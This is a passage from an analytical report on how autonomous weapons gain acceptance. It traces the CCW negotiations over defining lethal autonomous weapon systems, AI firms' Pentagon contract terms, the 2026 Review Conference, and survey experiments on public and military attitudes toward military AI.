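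Equipment has been slower to follow, because building factories, testing systems and training crews takes years. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. That November, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme faced immense technical and staffing challenges. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems.

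Military hardware tends to last, while the effects of contracts vary in how long they last. The Phalanx entered service in 1980 and Patriot in 1984, and both are still in use, though the armed forces have changed their software and firing procedures many times. Google left Maven within a year of the protests and the programme carried on, whereas the Pentagon's lack of F-35 data rights has caused it problems for much longer. Anthropic's exclusions came under attack within months of its first large Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025.

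Vague written rules have survived better than precise ones. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has remained through three changes of president, while the rule on lost communications was dropped in the first major revision. Leaders have little reason to repeal wording that does not constrain them, but somebody eventually wants to remove a precise limit, whether it is in a directive or a contract.

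OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon could properly test this. The two reached their agreement on the day the government broke with Anthropic, and OpenAI published part of the text. The published text cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and OpenAI said that its models must stay within that version's standards even if the department later changes the policy. The two parties could still renegotiate, and lawyers have questioned how much the clause would prevent. But if the new directive turns out to be looser and the Pentagon keeps to the 2023 standard when it uses OpenAI's models, the contract will have preserved a rule that the government had dropped.

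## The record of the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An American defence secretary can rewrite national policy alone, but any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a text at the UN. A government that dislikes a draft therefore has to request different wording, and usually has to give a reason. We can use those requests to test whether states used the talks to protect weapons they already own. If they did, they should have asked for wording that excludes those weapons, and later drafts should contain that wording.

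### The first decade

The parties began holding informal annual meetings on the subject in 2014. They replaced these with a formal expert group in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Nearly everyone agreed that an autonomous weapon "selects" its targets, but much of the early argument was about what selecting involves.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari (2026) traces the argument over what counts as selecting a target through a decade of working papers. In 2015 the ICRC counted searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target as parts of selecting it, a reading that covers most automatic air defences. Britain proposed a narrower one in 2018. It argued that a gun such as the Phalanx detects targets using parameters that people have set, but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. On that view, the Phalanx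 was not the kind of weapon under discussion. Britain's definition at the time left out every existing weapon, so the Phalanx got no special treatment, although the argument looks like an attempt to exempt it.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. None of the principles bans or exempts a particular weapon. In 2026 India was still quoting the principle that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

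A less famous conclusion from the same year had more effect on later drafts. The group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. The "or" meant that autonomy in any one of the three functions was enough. In 2025, delegations that wanted a narrower test joining the functions with "and" cited this sentence as their authority. Sari points out that they had the wording wrong, but the old agreed language evidently still carried weight with them.

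According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had also agreed by 2023 that states should restrict the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

### How the description of the weapon changed

In 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. Its description of an autonomous weapon kept changing.

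| Date | What the system does without a person | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identifies, selects and engages a target, or supports these tasks | First wording with provisional consensus |
| November 2024 | Identifies "and/or" selects a target, and engages it | No clause on support |
| May 2025 | Selects and engages | The chair treated identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages | A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets |
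| June 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | A weapon does not count when people determine the specific target or group of targets |
| September 2026 | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, with loss of life | The group of targets must also be "specific" |

The 2024 clause on support might have covered targeting aids, which armies were already using in war. It was dropped within three months. The motive may have been to protect those aids, but Sari's history gives no reason for the change, so the removal is weak evidence of that motive.

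The December draft, *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, kept open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any, so a government could hope to have its own weapons excluded later. By August 2026 the clause also allowed for later inclusion, so it no longer favoured exclusion.

By then the draft had a test for which weapons to exclude. At the 2 to 6 March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the December wording could extend to existing weapons such as fire-and-forget and homing missiles. In a paper the previous September, the United States had argued for excluding missiles that lock on to their target after launch. A new sentence in the draft on 5 March excluded a weapon when the people responsible for the attack choose "the specific target(s)". This is about as direct a sign of influence as a negotiating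 record can provide, because the complaint named existing weapons and the matching change came in the same week.

### Which weapons delegates wanted to keep out

The group returned to the sentence on 31 August, the first day of its last session. In the automatic transcript of that morning, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Brazil's delegate explained that the drafters had meant the sentence to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, "which have existed for a long time". Norway's delegate said that some governments also wanted to exclude close-in guns, such as the Phalanx. Norway saw no harm in covering these guns, because they raise no particular concerns about human control, but it accepted the need for a compromise. China wanted to exclude technologies "that have existed for long".

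That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Czechia asked the group to be careful about air and missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. The chair's next version did not exempt these defences.

The dispute then turned to time. Brazil worried that a munition given a specific target might search for it for hours or days while the situation on the ground changed. It proposed excluding a weapon only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair offered a shorter condition, "and the moment of engagement", but several governments objected, citing weapons already in service. Singapore's delegate said that nobody can fix in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. India made a similar point about cruise missiles, and Britain about mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided weapons.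 Britain preferred the word "circumstances", which it thought would not draw in munitions "that we already see in use".

Turkey opposed the condition. Its delegate warned that a loitering munition that selects when to strike would then count as autonomous even if a person had chosen the target, and called the original sentence "dear to our heart". Turkish industry makes and exports such munitions, including the Kargu-2. Pakistan welcomed the condition because it would classify such munitions as autonomous.

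Governments openly argued from the weapons they already had. But most of their examples were older weapons that pursue a target a person has picked, and the same line could have been drawn without knowing about those weapons. Existing use probably explains why delegates pressed for an exclusion, while the principle that people should choose targets explains much of what the exclusion covered.

### Capability instead of purpose

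The group adopted its report on 4 September. Paragraph 25, as quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without intervention by its operator.

Earlier that day the chair had put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so what matters is what a system can do. A weapon that can attack on its own therefore has the relevant capability even if its owner has never used it that way. The chair added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function.

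Those proposals had come from China, Israel and India. China went furthest, proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of an exempt device that lights up a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, kill somebody. But the wording would also have exempted the Phalanx, which is built to hit missiles, the Harpy, which is built to hit radars, and probably a drone built to hunt tanks, although it would kill the crew. It would have covered mostly weapons built to hunt people.

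Israel asked the group to replace "can" with "is designed to", and India preferred the same words but said they were not a red line. This proposal was milder, because the Harpy is designed to find and attack targets by itself and would still have counted. The new wording might most obviously have exempted weapons whose makers promise that an operator approves each attack, even if the software could attack without approval. Bode found that many loitering munitions appear to have this latent ability, which suggests that the exemption could have covered many weapons.

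Israel could cite precedent, since existing CCW protocols define weapons by what they are designed to do, as in the ban on lasers designed to blind. The chair replied with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be extremely effective against tanks. Norway's delegate added that intentions are hard to prove and that most weapons are built to cause a physical effect, not specifically to kill. Both objections are stronger for software than for guns, because an update can give a weapon a new ability without changing the purpose its makers originally documented.

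Israel, India, the United States, Russia and South Korea also wanted the description to mention lethal force or death. Panama's delegate asked whether that would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb but did not kill them. An earlier draft had defined "lethal", but the drafters removed the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. As a compromise, the final wording requires that the system be able to kill, but a companion clause still covers such a system when somebody uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

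### A formation or a type of tank

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC had warned that a "group" might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. An operator could then order a weapon to attack tanks, leave it to find them, and argue that a person had chosen the targets. Pakistan's delegate made the same point more sharply, arguing that the sentence excluding some weapons could undo the one before it. Under that earlier sentence, a weapon still counts when people have only set the characteristics of its targets, but people usually define groups by their characteristics.

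Several delegations wanted to write "group of specific targets" instead. The chair refused, because each target would then have to be specific and the word "group" would add nothing. On the last day he kept the wording but recorded an understanding that a specific group is one determined by the people behind the attack, such as "a particular formation". If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is still covered.

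His example closely resembles the one in the 2023 American directive, which also distinguishes a particular formation of tanks from a model of tank. He may have borrowed it, but no delegate cited the directive in the debate on 31 August, and the American delegation had previously thought the word "specific" redundant there. An understanding read out by a chair carries less weight than agreed text. A government that wanted to treat "enemy tanks of this model" as a group could still try to argue that the wording of the text allows it.

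### A gun, a missile and a loitering munition

A Phalanx in automatic mode has the capability that paragraph 25 describes, so it is a lethal autonomous weapon system. It searches for targets, ranks them and fires without an operator, and it could kill the crew of an aircraft. The officer who switches it on has chosen only a class of target, roughly anything that approaches the ship like a missile, and the computer determines which objects belong to that class. When several missiles approach, the computer ranks them and fires at one of them first, which is selecting in any ordinary sense of the word, though Britain could repeat its 2018 argument that the gun merely detects.

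Manual mode is harder to classify. If an operator picks each target, the exclusion seems to apply, even though the gun's capabilities are unchanged. Because half of the paragraph concerns the machine and half concerns the attack, switching modes could move the same gun into or out of the description. A navy reviewing the gun before buying it would be wise to assume automatic mode.

Suppose a crew has located an enemy radar and fires a radar-seeking missile at it. The missile steers by the radar's signals, but people chose the target, so it falls outside the definition. Sari came to the same view of such weapons before the group settled its final text, arguing that the seeker improves the aim but does not choose between targets. If the crew only suspects that there are radars somewhere in a valley and lets the same missile attack whichever it finds, the missile falls within the definition.

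The Harpy falls into the same category as that second missile. Its crew gives it an area and a library of radar signals, and it finds the individual radar. Sari calls this genuine target selection. A loitering munition falls outside the definition for any attack in which its operator watches the video and marks one truck.

Brazil's case shows the weakness of the test. An operator marks a truck on an open road, the link fails, and three hours later the munition finds the same truck beside a hospital. The chair based the explanation on who had chosen the target and did not mention time. That explanation would exclude the munition, even though nobody has judged the attack beside the hospital. France's delegate stressed that humanitarian law still applies to every excluded weapon, but the additional measures on human control would not apply to this one.

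Existing weapons thus fall on both sides of the line, which one would not expect if states had simply drafted the text to exclude their own arsenals. They could leave the Phalanx in because doing so placed few new limits on it. Pakistan's delegate reminded the room that the description itself prohibits nothing, and a ship's gun can already mostly meet the measures elsewhere in the report, such as limits on where and how long a system operates and a way to switch it off.

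### The limit that disappeared

The December draft also called for states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC described this as a restriction to military objectives "by nature" and objected that it had since been removed from the draft. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only because of its current use, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

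This restriction would have turned early practice into a rule. As Sari notes, armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against things that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Those conditions were a large part of why even campaigners accepted the Phalanx. A government whose automatic weapons fire only at missiles and radars would have given up only future uses by accepting the limit. Some governments may have wanted to keep the option of those uses, or they may have objected to any rule that goes beyond existing law. In either case, decades of restrained practice did not by themselves produce a norm that states were ready to write down. Only a general measure on limiting the types of target remained, and it does not specify which types are acceptable.

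The ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and it warned that they might also be used in law enforcement or misused by armed groups. Its proposed ban covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase matches the CCW's definition of a mine, so the ICRC was reusing the wording of a rule about a very simple autonomous weapon in a proposed rule about its successors. The ICRC nonetheless called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations without these additions, and the chair mentioned neither when he presented his revised text on 3 September.

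According to the United Nations transcript, he did announce a further loss that day, the removal of a paragraph in the December text under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

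### Turkey's reservations and Sari's doubts

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey read its understandings of the text into the record. It accepted the text as a technical reference that creates no new obligations. It understood "must" in the text to restate each state's existing duties, and noted that it has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It did not accept that the formulations reflect customary law, or that the references to control and human judgement set a new legal standard or require constant direct control at every phase. In its view, a weapon may act autonomously within a mission that a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. Turkey added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

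These reservations make it harder to treat Turkey's agreement as evidence that it believes the law requires these things, which is one half of the test for customary law. They also show that Turkey expected others to use the text later, since it would otherwise have had little reason to make them. Other delegations were similarly careful. Russia accepted the arrangements for non-governmental groups to take part, but insisted that the arrangements set no precedent. Norway's delegate wanted a broad description of the weapons because "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". This is good evidence that diplomats believe early wording binds, though they could be wrong.

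In his post for EJIL: Talk!, Sari criticises the words "operating together" in the adopted paragraph. They replaced "functionally integrated", which had tied each component to the working of a weapon. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new, looser wording, what counts as part of the "weapon system" could change from one attack to the next in a network where one sensor spots a target, a program confirms it and any of several launchers may fire. States might then have to carry out weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the old and new wordings mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

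If Sari is right, the text covers some targeting aids, because a program that feeds targets to an autonomous launcher is operating together with a weapon. Australia's delegate had said that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems. On Sari's reading, states have described the subject more broadly than several of them intended, and the text covers software that the American directive does not. Governments will probably apply a narrower reading in practice, because few would agree to review every radar and database as part of a weapon. Their practice would then settle what the paragraph means, much as Bode and Huelss would predict.

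In the longer working paper, Sari also doubts that more argument over "identify" and "select" will help. "Identify" alone had at least five meanings in the talks, from noticing an object to deciding that it is a lawful target. Even with a Harpy, people do part of the selecting when they decide which radar signals to put in its library. He suggests asking instead which tasks the operator performs and which the machine performs. He argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so an operator who launches a weapon against a category of targets cannot fully meet that duty at launch. The older weapons are a poor precedent here, because a radar signal is nearly enough to establish whether a target is military, while the shape of a vehicle in a town is not.

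### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference met from 16 to 20 November. The expert group recommended that the parties endorse its set of elements, without deciding what kind of instrument they might become, and agree by consensus on how the work should continue.

Supporters of a treaty wanted to begin negotiating at once. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text from the UN talks. This was a stricter test than being open to a treaty in general. Brazil spoke for 39 parties that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The African parties agreed, but did not want the measures to constrain lawful development and acquisition for legitimate defence.

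European governments were divided. France, Germany, Italy and all five Nordic countries joined Brazil's statement, but Britain, Poland and Czechia did not. Finland joined in the same year that its withdrawal from the mine ban took effect, so a government that feels threatened by Russia may reject one weapons treaty and still support talks on another. In the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus.

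Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The United States had helped draft paragraph 25 and called agreement on it a potentially "tremendous advance". Washington was willing to describe the weapons but, like Russia, was unwilling to open treaty negotiations on them.

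The expert group now has two years to draft an instrument, which could become a binding protocol or a non-binding political text. Opponents of a treaty can therefore still veto the outcome, though supporters kept a text to work from.

A clause in paragraph 25 allows states to modify the description later and to include or exclude types of system. When the group resumes its work in 2027, Turkey can ask it to exclude more loitering munitions and Brazil can ask it to include the ones that search for hours, but any single government can block either change by objecting.

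## Opinion surveys and experiments on the acceptance of autonomous weapons

Historians and negotiators can observe what states did, but they can rarely tell what would have happened without the early weapon. In survey experiments, researchers can vary a cause deliberately. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group a slightly different account of a weapon, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the account. However, these experiments measure people's opinions, which are not the same as norms among states.

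### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of baseline opinion, without random assignment. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Interviews ended on 2 March 2026, two days after the attack on Iran began, so the answers can reflect little of the debate over AI targeting in that war.

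Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

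The autonomous system was the least popular of these in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). American averages were 5.22 for the satellite images, 4.85 for air-strike targets and 4.31 for the autonomous system. In Taiwan, even the autonomous system averaged 5.06.

Americans also agreed strongly, at 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Many must have endorsed that principle and still rated the autonomous system fairly well. Perhaps they pictured something like a Phalanx, since the question described a defensive system. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to count for more against an offensive one.

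The best predictor of support was a person's view of AI in general. Among otherwise similar people, those who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher. A one-point difference in willingness to use military force was associated with a difference of only 0.17 points in the rating of military uses. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the average rating of all six uses, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous system.

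If general attitudes toward AI drive these answers, good experiences with civilian AI could do more to make a later weapon acceptable than decades of using automated naval guns. The survey cannot establish that attitudes have this effect, because it only shows which opinions occur together. People who thought AI was dangerous were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its enemies will have anyway. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would also exaggerate the link between seeing benefits in AI and supporting its military use.

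Many respondents had no settled view. In France, 433 of the 1,000 did not rate all six uses. An experimenter should be able to change such opinions fairly easily, but later news coverage could perhaps reverse the change just as easily.

### Whether a rival's weapon changes minds

The experiments grew out of campaigners' legal argument that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience". The Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of war, appeals to that conscience. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim in a 2013 survey, which she describes in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Most Americans opposed the weapons, including most military personnel.

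Her colleague Michael Horowitz then tested how firm that opposition was. In an American experiment, he asked some people a plain question and gave others a context, such as foreign competition, protection for American troops, or a weapon more effective than the alternatives. Support rose among people told that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect soldiers. Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that his respondents were a convenience sample, not a representative one, but that those asked the plain question were opposed, much as Carpenter's respondents had been.

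Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only contexts favourable to the weapons. Horowitz accepted that he had not included a version in which they performed worse than the alternatives, and suspected that including one would have increased opposition. This matters for precedent because people usually hear about an earlier weapon through an account of what it did. Those who hear that the Phalanx protects sailors may react differently from those who hear that Patriot shot down friendly pilots.

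*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) also examined competition, with 2,500 American respondents. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

A Gallup poll suggests how large such a shift might be. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53 per cent did if another country was developing them. Axios does not mention random assignment, so the 14-point difference is weaker evidence of cause than an experimental result would be.

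These findings come closest to showing the effect of a precedent, but a rival's weapon is also a threat, and fear alone could explain the rise in support. Fear is a less likely explanation for the effect of an ally's programme, because an ally poses little threat. People may take the programme as a sign that the weapon is normal or that it works, or they may dislike falling behind. Respondents also learned that others were developing a weapon, not that anyone had used it, and they then judged the same kind of weapon rather than a more capable one.

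Horowitz told a student newspaper that when people hear adversaries already have the technology, their moral qualms "go away" (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). But the 2025 experiment suggests that people can want their country to match a rival and still want rules that bind both.

### What officers and the public want from the machine

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior American officers, who are closer to the decisions. In October 2023 he asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful enemy. He randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its accuracy, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on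 the original scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the description | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| A different country also using the technology | No clear effect |

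Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. The officers trusted systems with shared control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Full autonomy reduced their trust further when the technology carried out strikes.

The last row of the table is only limited evidence against precedent, because Lushenko did not include a version in which nobody else had adopted the technology. He varied whether the other user was China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia, and found that this made little difference to officers' trust. Officers might still trust a weapon more once somebody else has it. One officer also worried that if China had adopted the technology, it might have developed ways to defeat it. Wider use can make a weapon less attractive, as in the version of Arthur's model where *r* is negative.

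In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how three worries affect public support for autonomous weapons: accidents, unclear responsibility and the indignity of being killed by a machine. According to Lushenko's summary, the risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support the most.

*Mind over Metal*, a newer study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, examined opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected opinion similarly in all four countries. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

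These results suggest that an early weapon's performance could affect acceptance of a later one. Years of accurate use might persuade people that machines make few mistakes, and a notorious accident might persuade them of the opposite. Judging the later weapon by the earlier one's performance is reasonable only if the two do similar jobs.

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish people who object to something inherent in autonomous weapons from those who worry about outcomes, and ask whether each group holds its view as a moral conviction. Moral conviction was common in their two American surveys, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A good safety record could therefore reassure people who worry about civilian deaths, but it probably wouldn't sway those who think a machine should never decide to kill.

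### An experiment on precedent itself

None of these studies tests whether the use of a crude autonomous weapon affects people's acceptance of a more capable one. No known experiment has randomly assigned people to learn about the use of an early autonomous weapon and then asked them to judge a more advanced successor.

Research on other weapons gives indirect reason to expect early deployments to affect the acceptance of later systems. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults to judge military strikes that varied in weapon type, effectiveness and civilian deaths. Deaths mattered most, but respondents also judged weapons by category, finding cyber attacks the most acceptable and nuclear weapons the least. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when it was less effective or killed more people. Autonomous weapons were not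 among the categories, but if people judge them the same way, their acceptance of a new machine may depend largely on whether they see it as another air defence system or as a "killer robot".

Allison and colleagues also cite Post and Sechser (2017), who argue that information about the long record of not using nuclear weapons, combined with information about their immorality, can temper strategic thinking about them. This suggests that a precedent of restraint may influence people, as a precedent of use may.

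A direct test could start with three groups. The first would read nothing about earlier weapons. The second would read that navies have for decades used guns that automatically choose and fire at incoming missiles, though an officer can stop them. The third would read about the same guns, but with a person approving every shot. Everyone would then judge the same ground robot, which searches a town and chooses targets among the vehicles and people there. All three groups would get the same information about the robot's error rate, the enemy's weapons and the lives at stake. Otherwise, participants might take the navies' use of such guns as a sign that the robot works or that the country needs it.

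If the second group accepted the robot more readily than the third, the cause would be the prior autonomous use, not just hearing about naval guns. Some participants should judge a new ship's gun instead of the robot. If the precedent made people more willing to accept the gun but not the robot, that would mean they recognised its limits.

The experiment could also measure a standard of human control directly, by asking how many seconds a supervisor should have to stop the robot. Half of those who read about the automatic guns would learn that naval officers get four seconds, and half that they get thirty. The first half might give shorter answers simply because any number can pull people's estimates towards it. To measure that effect, a further group should see "four seconds" in an irrelevant place, such as the time the gun takes to turn. The results would suggest that people had treated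 the navy's practice as a standard only if the first half gave shorter answers than this further group.

The researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need only about 200 per group to detect a shift as big as the one in the Gallup poll. They should question people again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasts, and repeat the test with officers and procurement officials. They could also measure whom people blame when the robot kills civilians, as *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) did for drone operators.

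Even a clear survey result would be evidence of influence on opinion, not of lock-in, because respondents do not have to pay for new software or retrain a crew, as a military switching systems would.

### Why governments may do something else

Governments have often disregarded majority opinion on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) reported a December 2018 Ipsos poll covering 26 countries, in which 59 per cent of Russians, 54 per cent of Britons and 52 per cent of Americans opposed these weapons, and pointed out that their governments worked against a ban. More recently, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the United States helped to prevent treaty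 negotiations at the UN.

A government can also choose which poll to believe. Gallup's 39 per cent support was for developing "AI-enabled weapons". In a poll for ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, only 21 per cent of Americans supported developing *and deploying* "AI-controlled weapons". Rocco's *New Poll* reports an advocacy group's poll in which 75 per cent agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. An official could agree with that too, because "meaningful" is vague.

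Procedural norms are even harder to study this way, because they usually get little publicity, and a survey that explains a four-second limit to voters publicizes it.

Public opinion sometimes influences decision-makers. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which senior politicians changed their views after seeing poll results, and in which public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. People also take cues from their leaders. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats came to support the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans were against it. A government that deploys a weapon may therefore create some of the public approval it later cites to justify its decision.

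Officers' opinions may have a more direct effect. Lushenko notes that officers may have to adopt AI if politicians and senior commanders order it, but that their rank gives them some freedom to decide how the armed forces develop it, train with it and fit it into operations. Officers who distrust full autonomy might be unable to stop the purchase of an autonomous weapon, but they could still require a person to approve each attack.
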